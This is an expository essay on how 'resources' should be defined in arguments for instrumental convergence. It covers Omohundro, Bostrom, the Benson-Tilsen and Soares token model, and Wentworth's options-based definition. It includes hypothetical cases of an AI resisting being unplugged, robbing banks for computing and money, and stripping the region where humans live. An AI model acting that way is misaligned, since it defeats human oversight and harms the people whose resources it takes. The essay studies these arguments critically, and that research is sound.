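# Defining resources by an agent's long-term options in the analysis of instrumental convergence

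## What is instrumental convergence, and where do resources come in?

In ordinary speech, a resource is something people can use to get other things done, such as fuel, money, land or time. The concept has a more specific role in the theory of rational agents, where an agent is anything that acts in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company, a robot or a possible future AI system. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, and the standard example is getting resources. If the claim is right, an observer who doesn't know an agent's ultimate goals can still predict that it will try to get resources.

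How useful that prediction is depends on what counts as a resource. If resources are matter and energy, agents with unknown goals will compete for ore and sunlight. If money is also a resource, they will compete for customers too. And if a good position can be a resource, an agent that already has all the fuel it can use may still fight for the only bridge over a river. Arguments for instrumental convergence often give examples of resources without defining the term.

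### The convergence claim

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it pursues because reaching it helps with something else. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difference with airline passengers. Nearly all of them bought a ticket, but they did so because they wanted to be somewhere else, not because they enjoy buying tickets.

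The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His running example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot has a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The goal doesn't include survival, but the robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Because its utility function doesn't penalize theft, it could get both by breaking into computers and robbing banks.

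Years later, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) compressed each drive into a single sentence. The one about resources is roughly that if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better chess, you should try to get more resources. This is hard to deny because it assumes that resources help. Defining "resource" as "whatever helps" makes that assumption true by definition, but tells us nothing about what the robot will try to get. To predict that, we need a way to identify resources first, and then a reason to think that having more of them helps.

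The usual form of the instrumental convergence thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argues that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because he thinks it suggests a felt urge, which most people don't have when they file a tax return, even though they have good instrumental reasons to file one.

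There is a gap between Bostrom's two steps. A thing can be useful for nearly every goal and still be something that hardly any sensible agent pursues, because something else does the job better. Arbital has the example of a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco, which certainly gets the buyer there, when another seller is asking $400. The entry accordingly puts the claim in terms of best plans. Take a policy π, meaning a complete plan of action, and a utility function U that represents a goal. The best policy for that goal is the one with the highest expected utility:

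π* = argmax E[U | π]

Let X be a class of policies, such as those that involve gathering resources. X is instrumentally convergent if π* is in X for the great majority of goals. The entry suggests a threshold of 90 per cent of a large class of simple utility functions, but describes this threshold as arbitrary. The definition allows exceptions. For example, an agent with a small, bounded task and a penalty for side effects might gather only the minimum it needs.

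The claim that X is instrumentally convergent is easier to defend when X is broad. The Arbital entry points out that "acquire resources" is a safe candidate because it is so general that it is hard to think of a better plan that acquires none. "Acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is much riskier, since a better method may well exist. Similarly, the claim is easy to believe while "resources" is left vague, but once someone specifies which things count as resources, each needs its own argument.

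Not everyone accepts the claim, even in its careful form. The philosophers Gallow and Thorstad have recently raised doubts, and in response Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a qualified version for power, which he takes to include resources.

### What Omohundro and Bostrom list

In a passage that Arbital quotes, Omohundro's original paper lists four resources: space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). The next sentence states the convergence claim: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." The transcript of his March 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists the same four.

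The list changes elsewhere. Omohundro (2007), an October 2007 lecture in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, includes money with free energy, space, time and matter among the things an irrational agent stands to lose. A little later in the lecture, the examples of resources a system would want to acquire are money, energy and power. By 2013, the chess robot seeks computing power and money. These lists are only examples, so they don't contradict each other, but they leave unclear whether money belongs with free energy, space, time and matter or is only a means of getting them.

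Bostrom names time, space, matter and free energy as basic resources and adds computational resources, which could let an agent run faster or for longer. He also argues that an agent might keep accumulating resources even when its goal seems modest. An agent that cares only about one small region, such as its home planet, could use material from elsewhere to build defences around the region, or computers that work out better ways of using it. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to keep checking the count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to do so.

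However, the value of resources depends on what an agent's technology lets it do with them. Bostrom argues that with mature technology, the basic resources could serve almost any goal. An agent that cannot turn raw matter into useful equipment, or cannot get hold of it easily, may not find it worth the effort to collect more.

### Why a list is not a definition

Money illustrates the problem with listing resources. The chess robot wants money because booksellers and tutors accept it. If the same robot were on an empty planet with a vault full of banknotes, it would have as much money as before but couldn't buy a single lesson. The notes might still be useful as paper or fuel, but then they would count as matter or free energy, and their face value would be irrelevant. Money is a resource because of what the robot can do with it in a given situation, and a list that just includes "money" leaves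 this out.

A defender of the lists could drop money, on the grounds that it is only a claim on other things, and keep the four physical items. Omohundro's paper offers something like a criterion for those four, since it describes them as what all computation and physical action requires. But the convergence claim is about the benefit of having more of something, and being necessary doesn't by itself make a thing useful to have more of. For example, a robot that has to open one door needs a key, but a second copy of the key doesn't let it reach anywhere new. A thing can also be useful to have more of without being necessary, as money is for the chess robot, which can play without a tutor.

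The physical list also gives little guidance in an environment with unfamiliar rules. In an example on Arbital, a traveller lands on a distant planet and finds enormous metal pipes and superconducting cables. The traveller can guess that someone built them for a purpose, without knowing the purpose, because moving energy efficiently would help with so many possible projects. This inference is sensible, but it relies on what the traveller already knows about energy. In a strategy game or a simulated economy, free energy may not exist, or may be unlimited, and something else will be scarce. The four names on the list don't help an observer identify it. The observer needs a description of what makes energy useful for nearly everything, stated generally enough to apply to other quantities.

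Omohundro's "resource balance principle" is a rule for dividing any divisible resource among an agent's parts, but whoever applies it must already know what the resource is. His 2007 Stanford lecture starts with two programs that share a fixed amount of memory S. If the first gets s and the second gets S − s, their running times are T₁(s) and T₂(S − s), and the aim is to minimize the total. At the best split, unless one program gets all the memory, a little extra memory would speed up both programs equally, so T₁′(s) = T₂′(S − s). If one program would gain more than the other, moving memory to it would cut the total. The principle also applies only to things that come in amounts, so it can't be used for something like a bridge's location, which can't be split between two programs.

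### A robot with a fuel tank

A small example introduces most of the terms needed to treat the question more exactly. A robot can move between three places in a row: a depot, a bridge and a mine. Its tank holds at most two units of fuel. Moving to a neighbouring place burns one unit, waiting burns none, and there is nowhere to refuel.

The robot's state is a full description of its situation at one moment, here its place and its fuel, so that (depot, 2) means that it is at the depot with a full tank. There are nine states in all. At each step the robot takes an action, which is to move or to wait, and receives a reward, a number that says how well that step went by the lights of its goal. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Since the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and the robot's earlier route makes no difference, the whole arrangement is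 a Markov decision process, or MDP. (In general an action may lead to several possible next states with fixed probabilities. This robot never slips.)

The usual way to weigh rewards now against rewards later is with a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step that it begins at the mine and nothing elsewhere. If it starts at the mine and stays, its total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). If it starts at (depot, 2), it spends two steps travelling first, so its total is γ²/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.5 those totals are 2 and 0.5, so the distance reduces the robot's total by three quarters. With γ = 0.99 they are 100 and about 98, so the distance hardly matters. From (depot, 1) the total is zero for any γ, because the robot runs dry at the bridge.

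Discounting alone does not stop an agent from gathering resources, as Bostrom shows in a footnote. Suppose an agent can spend resources worth c at a future time t to send out one more probe, which brings back resources worth r after d more steps. With discount factor γ, the present value of the spending is γᵗc and the present value of the return is γᵗ⁺ᵈr. The factor γᵗ cancels, so the probe is worth sending whenever γᵈr > c, however large t is. The delay d still matters, so a very impatient agent may not send the probe.

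An MDP is adequate for the robot example, but MDPs are limited in generality because they assume that an agent's goal is to maximize a sum of discounted rewards. Tarsney considers this a fairly specific assumption about final goals. He instead uses finite decision trees, in which an agent may value the final outcomes in any way.

Its state has two parts that behave differently. Fuel is a stock, a quantity of something that the robot can spend. Its place on the map is a configuration, the part of the state that says where things are and how they are arranged. The lists of Omohundro and Bostrom consist mostly of stocks. Both parts affect where the robot can still end up:

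| State | Places where the robot can still end up |
|---|---|
| (depot, 0) | depot |
| (depot, 1) | depot, bridge |
| (depot, 2) | depot, bridge, mine |
| (bridge, 1) | depot, bridge, mine |
| (mine, 0) | mine |

At the depot, each extra unit of fuel lets the robot reach one more place, roughly as we would expect of a resource, and we can describe this effect without mentioning what the robot wants. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, made a similar proposal in 2020. He defined a resource as whatever determines an agent's long-term options, meaning the set of far-future outcomes it can still bring about from its present state. One question to settle is whether this definition is right.

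The other comes from the fourth row. A robot at the bridge with one unit of fuel can end up in every place that a robot at the depot with two units can, so its position seems to substitute for a unit of fuel. But the robot at the depot can drive to the bridge, which uses exactly one unit. Should the position count as a resource in its own right, or only as the fuel it would take to get there?

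## How does an early formal model define a resource?

Omohundro's short argument for gathering resources assumes that resources help. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to give the argument an exact form and prove something like this assumption. They describe a simple mathematical universe in which resources are tokens that let the agent holding them take actions it otherwise couldn't. They don't claim that the mathematics is hard, and they expect their theorems to look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

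### Regions and a pool of tokens

The universe consists of n regions. At each time step, region i is in some state sᵢ, and the agent chooses an action for every region. The region's next state depends only on its present state and the action taken there. The state sᵢ describes only one part of the world and leaves out what the agent is carrying, unlike the state of the robot with the fuel tank.

The agent's resources are in a separate pool. Let R be the finite set of all the tokens there could be, and Rᵗ the ones that the agent has at time t. Each time step then goes as follows:

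1. The agent divides some or all of its pool among the regions. It can't give the same token to two regions, and it may leave any token unallocated.
2. The share Rᵢ that a region receives determines which actions the agent can take there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write this set of actions as Aᵢ(Rᵢ). One action, HALT, needs no tokens, so the agent always has something it can do.
3. The action changes the region's state and returns some set of tokens, which may be larger than the share, smaller, or simply different.
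4. The new pool consists of the returned tokens and the ones that the agent left unallocated.

For example, if the agent allocates a saw to a forest, it can cut down a tree and get back the saw and some timber. If it then allocates the timber to a building site, it can put up a wall but doesn't get the timber back. Cutting down the tree relies on one resource and produces another, while putting up the wall consumes a resource.

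The agent's utility depends only on the final states of the regions. It is the sum U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ), so tokens left in the pool add nothing, and the agent wants resources only for what it can do with them. It chooses the strategy (a full sequence of actions and allocations) that leads to the highest final utility.

The tokens can stand for non-physical things. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent a technology as a token that the agent must have before it can convert some resources into others. They model space travel by making actions in a distant region ineffective until the agent has obtained and spent the tokens that stand for the trip. Money can also be treated as a token that permits purchases, so there is no need to decide whether it belongs on the same list as matter and free energy.

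### Why an extra token never hurts

Suppose two agents face the same universe, and the only difference is that one starts with an extra token. This agent can copy everything the other does and leave the extra token unallocated. The regions will respond in the same way, so the agent with the extra token can always do at least as well as the other. It does strictly better if its best strategy includes an action it couldn't take without the token.

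This argument assumes that storing resources takes up no limited capacity. Dolgov and Durfee (2011), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, study a planning model in which resources also permit actions, but each takes up part of a limited capacity, such as money or staff. In their example, a delivery company has a budget of 8. A truck costs 2, a forklift costs 3 and a mechanic costs 4, so the company can afford any two but not all three. It needs the truck for any delivery, the forklift to deliver appliances, and the mechanic to repair a broken truck. If the truck starts in good condition, the best choice is the truck and the forklift. If the truck starts broken, the best choice is the truck and the mechanic, because a forklift would only use up money needed for the mechanic. Dolgov and Durfee point out that without capacity limits, an agent would always do best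 to take every resource that might be useful.

Even with free storage, the argument covers only having a token. Getting one may use up other tokens or change a region the agent cares about, and the theorems have to account for both.

### Cheap lunches and the three theorems

Benson-Tilsen and Soares want to know when an agent will take resources from a region whose state doesn't matter to it. They call an agent indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value for every state of the region. They also need some terms for actions:

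- A null action returns no tokens beyond the share that the agent allocated. Any other action is non-null.
- An action preserves resources if it returns the whole share, with or without something extra.
- A cheap lunch is a plan for a single region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action is non-null.
- A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no tokens to begin with.

A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy for the other regions if it borrows only tokens that the strategy doesn't need there.

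By Theorem 1, if an agent is indifferent to region i and a cheap lunch there is compatible with an optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i. The lunch returns everything it borrows, so the agent can add it without disrupting the rest of its plan, and the agent doesn't care what happens to the region. The agent may therefore take the resources, but another optimal strategy might leave the region alone.

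Theorem 2 gives conditions under which an agent that is indifferent to region i must still act there. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose a better strategy b exists for those regions, with U(b) > u, and a compatible cheap lunch in region i would supply the tokens that b requires. Then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

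The proof compares two plans. In one, the agent takes the cheap lunch and uses the tokens it gains to carry out b. Region i contributes some constant c to its utility whatever happens there, so the total is U(b) + c. In the other plan, the agent takes only null actions in region i. These bring in no new tokens, so the agent can get at most u from the other regions, and its total is at most u + c. Since U(b) is greater than u, no plan that takes only null actions in region i can be optimal. An optimal plan doesn't have to include this particular cheap lunch, because there may be an even better way to use the region.

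Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about region i. Let Δ be the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility. The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds if U(b) > u + Δ. Benson-Tilsen and Soares regard this as partly confirming Omohundro's thesis.

The theorems cover fewer cases than the informal descriptions suggest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare a cheap lunch to making solar panels, which uses energy at first and returns it later. But their definition requires every action to return its whole share immediately, so making solar panels qualifies only if the modeller treats the whole project as a single step. Soares's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarized the result in *New paper* as showing that highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided that the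 resources are worth more than what it takes to extract them. This is plausible, but a cheap lunch never uses up any of the agent's tokens, so the theorems don't show how an agent would weigh such a loss.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy example, the Bit Universe. Each region holds the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and gives the agent one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy in a region to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Each region has a weight, and the agent's utility is the weighted sum of the number of 1s in each region at the end.

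Suppose that there are two regions with two bits each. Region h holds 1,0 and has weight 0, so the agent is indifferent to it. Region a holds 0,0 and has weight 1. The agent starts with no energy. Its best strategy takes three steps before it halts:

| Step | What the agent does | Region h | Region a | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,0 | 0,0 | 0 |
| 1 | Burns a bit in h | X,0 | 0,0 | 1 |
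| 2 | Burns the other bit in h and sets a bit in a | X,X | 1,0 | 1 |
| 3 | Sets the other bit in a | X,X | 1,1 | 0 |

The final utility is 2. If the agent leaves h alone, it has to get its energy from region a, where it can burn one bit to set the other, ending with X,1 and a utility of 1. In the terms of Theorem 2, u = 1 and U(b) = 2. Burning the bits in h needs no energy, so it is a free lunch, and every optimal strategy therefore takes resources from h.

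Now suppose that the agent cares about region h, which has weight w. Burning both of h's bits still gives a utility of 2. Leaving h alone gives 1 + w, because the 1 in region h now counts. The agent could also burn a bit in region a and use the energy to turn h into 1,1, which gives 2w. Burning h is therefore best for any w below 1, and improving h is best for any w above 1. Theorem 3 gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for taking resources from h. The state of h can make a difference of up to 2w, so the theorem applies only when 2 > 1 + 2w, that is, when w is below 1/2.

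The agent always interferes with h except at w = 1, where all three plans tie. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a more general result for regions of m bits. If the agent is indifferent to h and there are at least m zeros elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in h or all but one. If h has a positive weight, at most one 0 remains in h at the end.

They ask the reader to think of h as the region where humans live, and they use the model to answer people who expect powerful AI systems to leave humanity alone because resources are abundant elsewhere. They argue that an agent that can use two sources of energy has no reason to ignore the worse one, and point out that a square metre of land on Earth receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. However, abundance matters if the agent runs out of uses for energy. If region a had started as 1,1, the agent would have had nothing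 to spend energy on, and leaving h alone would have been as good as burning it. The weights matter too, and Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that designers could simply give the human region a large weight.

### The model's idealizations

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent always finds the best strategy, which no real system could do in a realistic environment. They expect a sufficiently powerful approximate maximizer to strip the same regions if it could work out how, but note that the model can't show when a limited agent would begin to do this. They suggest that a model of limited agents might also reveal other convergent goals, such as getting computing power.

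The agent is also separate from its environment, which makes its body and its computer awkward to represent. A modeller can imitate death by removing all of the agent's effective actions once certain regions enter certain states, and can represent computing power as a token that lets the agent act at every step instead of every hundredth step. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider these devices ad hoc. They also admit that real space has no built-in boundaries between regions, whereas in their model one region can affect another only through the agent's pool.

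Tarsney cites the division into regions and the rules for producing resources as examples of substantial assumptions about the environment, and concludes that such results can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. In a comment on *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, an online summary of the paper, a reader similarly argued that instrumental convergence is a claim about the world and so can't be proved mathematically, and that it takes further work to find out how much the result would change if the toy model were different. The reader still expected convergence to appear in many such models.

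### Resources without a location

Once a token is in the pool, the agent can allocate it to any region at the next step without using up other tokens. In the Bit Universe, energy from region h is immediately available in region a, however far apart the regions are. Suppose instead that sending one unit of energy from h to a used up another unit. Burning both bits in h would then give the agent only one usable unit in a, so its utility would be 1, the same as if it had left h alone. The condition for Theorem 2 would no longer hold, and the agent would have no reason to burn the bits in h.

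A modeller can add travel by hand, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares do for space travel. To include the robot with the fuel tank, we could create a token for each place. Moving from the depot to the bridge would use up the depot token and one unit of fuel, and return the bridge token. The robot's position would then be a resource in the same sense as its fuel, but only because we had defined it as one. We would also have to make sure that the robot never held two place tokens at once. And we still couldn't tell whether being at the bridge is worth anything beyond the fuel it takes to get there.

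### Who decides what counts as a resource

The same difficulty affects every token in the model. The modeller decides which tokens exist, which actions they permit and how the agent can get more of them. The formal definition doesn't require a token to permit any action, so a useless token would still belong to R, and an action that produced it would count as non-null. Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain why having more of a resource helps, or at least doesn't hurt. But their model, like the earlier lists, doesn't help identify the resources in an unfamiliar environment.

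Most later theorems about power-seeking don't use this definition. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that they build on a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which uses Markov decision processes and has no separate pool of resources.

Keeping the pool separate from the regions also leads to odd results. At the start of the Bit Universe example, the agent has no energy and region h holds two unburned bits. If it burns both and spends nothing, it has two units of energy and h holds X,X. Under the model's definition, its resources have gone from zero to two. But before burning anything, the agent already had the option of setting both bits in region a, and by burning the bits it lost the option of leaving h as it was. If we defined resources by what an agent can still bring about, we would have to count the unburned bits as well.

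## What does it mean to define resources by their effect on long-term options?

In 2020, Wentworth proposed defining resources by their effect on an agent's long-term options. The proposal grew out of his work on abstraction, in which he tries to explain why people can understand the world without tracking all its details. He argues that most details of a thing make no difference far away from it, then applies the same reasoning to an agent's present state and its distant future.

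### What still matters at a distance

Let X be some part of the world, such as the exact voltage of a transistor on a computer chip. Many other variables between X and the rest of the world add noise. Wentworth argues that only a limited summary of X, written f(X), still makes a difference beyond this noise. More than a few microns from the transistor, only whether it is on or off matters. Similarly, the gravitational pull between two distant stars depends on their mass, momentum and position, but not on how the plasma inside them is moving.

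Wentworth later made part of this argument precise in the Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. Suppose the message is "yes" or "no", and each player has a 1 per cent chance of passing on the opposite of what they heard. The chance that the nth player passes on the original answer is (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2, which is about 91 per cent for the 10th player, 57 per cent for the 100th and almost exactly 50 per cent for the 500th. A small loss at every step eventually destroys the information. But if the message is a sentence and every player keeps the number of words the same, the last player will know the length of the original, however long the line is.

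In general, let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the message after n steps. Since each message depends only on the one before it, the information about M₀ can stay the same or fall at each step, but can't rise. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Two neighbouring messages carry exactly the same information about M₀ only if some feature of one always equals some feature of the other:

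fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

and this feature contains everything that either message reveals about M₀. (One suitable feature is the set of probabilities that a well-informed listener would assign to the possible originals.) The theorem is that in the limit, only features conserved in this way carry information. As Wentworth explains in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, noise wipes out everything else. In a sealed box of gas, for example, collisions quickly scramble the positions of the molecules, but the energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same. Someone making long-term predictions about the gas can therefore ignore the rest.

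Wentworth models the world as a network of causes, in which a step can be a person in a line or any other boundary that effects must cross to get from the inside to the outside. The boundary might be a sphere around an object, or the whole state of the world at one moment, in which case distance is time. It has to include every route the effects can take. If the first player is still in the room and can repeat the message, that player's memory is also part of each later step, and the information was never lost.

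*Natural Abstractions*, other researchers' summary and critique of Wentworth's research, includes a formal proof of the theorem. But the theorem only describes what happens in the limit. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the boundaries can be close together or far apart, so they can't be used to tell three units of distance from ten. Wentworth agreed and said their purpose is to define what "far away" means. In the yes-or-no game, the answer is lost in the limit, but after ten players it is still mostly reliable. So an agent that plans ten steps ahead may have good reason to care about something that makes no difference in the limit.

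### From information to control

Now suppose an agent's goals only concern things far away from X. If it changes X in a way that leaves f(X) the same, nothing it cares about will change, so f(X) is the only thing about X that it has a reason to control. For example, someone running a calculation wants each transistor to be on or off at the right time, and doesn't care about the exact voltage. Wentworth told AXRP that an agent trying to influence distant things cares about summaries like f(X) because it has no other way to affect those things.

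This leads to a version of instrumental convergence. If two agents want different things far away, and both can influence those things only through f(X), they will compete to control f(X). Their goals don't need to have anything else in common.

Alexander Turner, whose model of power-seeking most later theorems use, thought Wentworth had stated this too strongly, because an agent that values every outcome equally has no reason to control either X or f(X). He suggested a weaker version: if the agents in Wentworth's claim care about controlling either, they care only about controlling f(X). This leaves open how many goals give an agent a reason to control a particular summary.

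Wentworth applies this to resources by letting X be the agent's whole present state and treating the far future as the distant place. He claims that what an agent can do in the far future depends mainly on the resources it acquires, and is otherwise mostly independent of its present choices. His example is a strategy game in which a player with enough time and resources can rebuild or reposition everything else. He also gives a short formal sketch using an MDP, in which f(X) is the information about the current state that is relevant to the agent's far-future options, so two states with the same long-run options have the same f(X). He expects power, in Turner's sense, to increase with f(X), because more long-run options mean more power.

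This sketch uses f(X) slightly differently from the Telephone Theorem, which is about what someone can predict rather than what an agent could do. Suppose a robot's owner has programmed it to stay at the depot. We can predict where it will be next year without knowing how much fuel it has, but the fuel still determines where it could go if its owner changed the program. A summary that is good enough for prediction can therefore leave out a resource. Wentworth's sketch avoids this by defining f(X) in terms of options, but the theorem then supports the sketch only by analogy. To apply the theorem directly, someone would have to show that the same summary is sufficient whichever policy the agent follows.

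Chaotic systems raise the opposite problem, since a detail can affect the far future without being useful to the agent. In Wentworth's example of billiard balls that never lose energy, each collision roughly doubles any uncertainty about a ball's direction, so moving one ball by a nanometre would soon greatly change where all the balls end up. A player could in principle use this to bring about a huge variety of arrangements, but would need almost perfect knowledge of every ball on the table. Ignorance of just one would spoil the plan. An agent's long-term options should therefore include only the outcomes that it could bring about on purpose, given what it can know.

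### Grouping states by their options

For a small MDP, we can turn Wentworth's sketch into a definition that anyone can apply:

1. Decide what counts as a far-future outcome.
2. For each state, work out which of these outcomes the agent could bring about by following some policy.
3. Put two states in the same group if they give the agent the same options.
4. Find the variables that tell the groups apart. These are the resources.

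Consider again the robot that moves between a depot, a bridge and a mine and burns a unit of fuel for each move. If the outcome is the place where it ends up, its nine states fall into six groups:

| Places where the robot can still end up | States in the group |
|---|---|
| depot | (depot, 0) |
| bridge | (bridge, 0) |
| mine | (mine, 0) |
| depot, bridge | (depot, 1) |
| bridge, mine | (mine, 1) |
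| depot, bridge, mine | (depot, 2), (bridge, 1), (bridge, 2), (mine, 2) |

Neither fuel nor place alone identifies the group. The three states with one unit of fuel, for example, are all in different groups. Both variables are therefore resources by this definition, although an extra unit of fuel doesn't always help. A robot at the bridge can already reach all three places with one unit, so a second doesn't let it reach any more.

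If the robot also has a lamp that it can turn on or off at any time without using fuel, the number of states doubles to eighteen, but there are still only six groups. This holds even if the lamp's final setting counts as part of the outcome, because the robot can choose either setting from any state. The lamp's present setting therefore isn't a resource, even though the robot fully controls it and the robot's owner might care about nothing else.

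The result depends heavily on what we count as an outcome. If we include the fuel left in the tank, all nine original states fall into separate groups. The robot can stay where it is with its fuel intact, but it can't return to a state after leaving it, because every move burns fuel and there is nowhere to refuel. So no two states offer the same outcomes. The summary then contains as much information as the state itself, so the definition hasn't simplified anything.

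Suppose instead that unused fuel slowly evaporates, but lasts long enough for the robot to finish any trip. In the far future the tank will always be empty, so outcomes will differ only in the robot's place, and there are again six groups. Like noise in Wentworth's argument, evaporation removes differences between states that would otherwise last forever, so the summary can be smaller than the state.

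The groups also don't determine a unique set of variables. We could describe the robot's options by the places nearest to and farthest from the depot that it can still reach. These two variables distinguish the six groups just as well as fuel and place do. The definition specifies what information the resources must contain, but we need a further reason to prefer one description to another, such as that amounts of fuel can be added together.

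### Deriving resources from options

Wentworth starts with what an agent can do in the long run, identifies the few variables this depends on, and calls those variables resources. He suggests people do something similar when they decide intuitively what to call a resource. The usual explanation of why agents want resources, that having more lets an agent do more things, assumes we already know what the resources are.

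A list of resources that includes money needs an exception for the chess robot's banknotes on an empty planet. If we start with options instead, we don't need the exception, because the face value of the notes makes no difference to what the robot can do there.

Turner agreed with the proposal in a comment. He already understood resources in terms of POWER, his measure of how well a state serves goals in general, and suggested defining them as the things that tend to increase an agent's POWER. He thought this fitted Wentworth's account. Wentworth also expected the two approaches to agree, but he criticized Turner's model for treating the state of the world as a single object without parts. The model can show that one state is better than another for most goals, but not which part of the state makes it better.

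In the robot example, we described each state by a place and an amount of fuel. If we had just numbered the states from 1 to 9, we could have found the same six groups, but there would have been no fuel variable to identify as a resource. Wentworth therefore prefers a model in which the world is a network of variables and the agent makes decisions at some of them. Turner replied that he liked having a definition of power-seeking that didn't depend on how someone describes the states, but agreed that a more detailed theory probably should depend on it.

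Wentworth had another reason to want a definition of resources. Coherence theorems imply, roughly, that an agent either acts as if it were maximizing expected utility or wastes resources. To prove that an agent is wasteful, we need something it could always use more of, usually money. But then we have assumed that resources exist and that we know what they are. In a review of an essay on these theorems by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wentworth argued that a better theorem would derive resources instead of taking them as basic. Turner thought Wentworth was on the right track, and quoted this passage in a 2021 post on preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms, a standard set of conditions for representing preferences by expected utility.

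Wentworth tentatively suggests that an agent makes decisions in several contexts that affect each other only through a small amount of information, and that this information is the resources. For example, a family's choice of dinner usually affects its summer holiday only through the cost. If the family could have had the same dinner for less, it has wasted money that would have given it more choice of holidays. We can conclude this without knowing whether the family prefers mountains or beaches.

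Finding resources in an unfamiliar world is harder. Wentworth has asked what program could identify everything that works as a resource in a simulation with strange physics, and he considers the problem unsolved. Grouping states works for a robot with nine states, but a world with just 100 on-off variables has more than 10³⁰ states. We would also need to know which variables to look for.

### Is the claim then true by definition?

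If resources are whatever widens an agent's options, it is hardly surprising that agents with many different goals find them useful. Defining a resource as "whatever helps" had the same problem. Tarsney thinks that resources clearly increase an agent's power, and that one could argue that all plausible convergent goals either are forms of power or contribute to it. If power means having more options, then on Wentworth's definition resources increase power simply because of what the word "resource" means.

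However, even with this definition, "agents seek resources" isn't entirely a tautology, because an agent may not want more options. For example, an agent moving through a branching tree might care only about the end point it reaches. At each fork, most goals favour the branch with more end points, but whatever its goal, the agent finishes at a single end point with no options left. Turner originally claimed that optimal policies tend to seek power in general, but had to restrict the claim after other researchers pointed out an error.

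These exceptions show that the claim could be false, but they don't make it informative. A better reply is that the definition doesn't establish two substantial claims about the world: that an agent's long-term options depend on a small summary of its state, and that most goals give agents a reason to control the same summary. If either is false, we can still define resources this way, but we can't use the definition to predict what agents with unknown goals will compete for.

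Wentworth describes a universe with no small summary, which would behave like a cryptographic hash function, where changing one bit of the input unpredictably changes much of the output. Most parts of this universe would be closely entangled with most others, and any prediction would require almost perfect knowledge of the whole. An agent's options would depend on everything, so the only "resource" would be the universe's complete state.

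Suppose a robot is in a room with twenty switches, which will lock in position tonight. Tomorrow, the only door will open if an odd number of them are up. Someone who checks only nineteen of the switches can't tell whether the robot will be able to leave. The robot also has nothing to accumulate, because turning one more switch up is as likely to keep the door shut as to open it. Saying that the robot "seeks resources" when it tries to get an odd number of switches up wouldn't tell us which way it wants any particular switch.

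In this example, only a single yes or no about the switches matters, so the summary is as small as it could be. So for the definition to be useful, the summary must also depend on the state in a fairly simple way. Fuel meets this condition because a robot with more fuel can generally go farther. A real hash function would be even worse than the switches, because it would have no simple rule like counting how many switches are up.

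Our universe doesn't seem to be like this, at least for everyday objects. We can predict what a dog will do without knowing the positions of the molecules in its cells. In his slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth presents as an empirical finding that people can divide the world into chunks with low-dimensional summaries, and argues that something like this must often be true for science to work. On AXRP, he gave the example of a water bottle. It contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers can describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

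This is good evidence that small summaries are often enough for prediction. It is weaker evidence about long-term options, because an observer could predict the behaviour of the robot at the depot without knowing how much fuel it had. The Telephone Theorem doesn't settle the matter either, because it implies that only conserved information survives in the limit, not that there is little of it. Wentworth used to assume, based on intuitions from physics, that conserved information would be low-dimensional in practice, but after criticism he accepted that this was arguably not true in general.

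Summaries can also be small but differ between goals. Filan described a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that different information can persist in different directions. An agent whose goals lie in the path of the first antenna would want to control the television signal, while an agent whose goals lie in the path of the second would care about the heart rates. Both would try to influence something far away through a small summary of the same house, but they would have no reason to compete.

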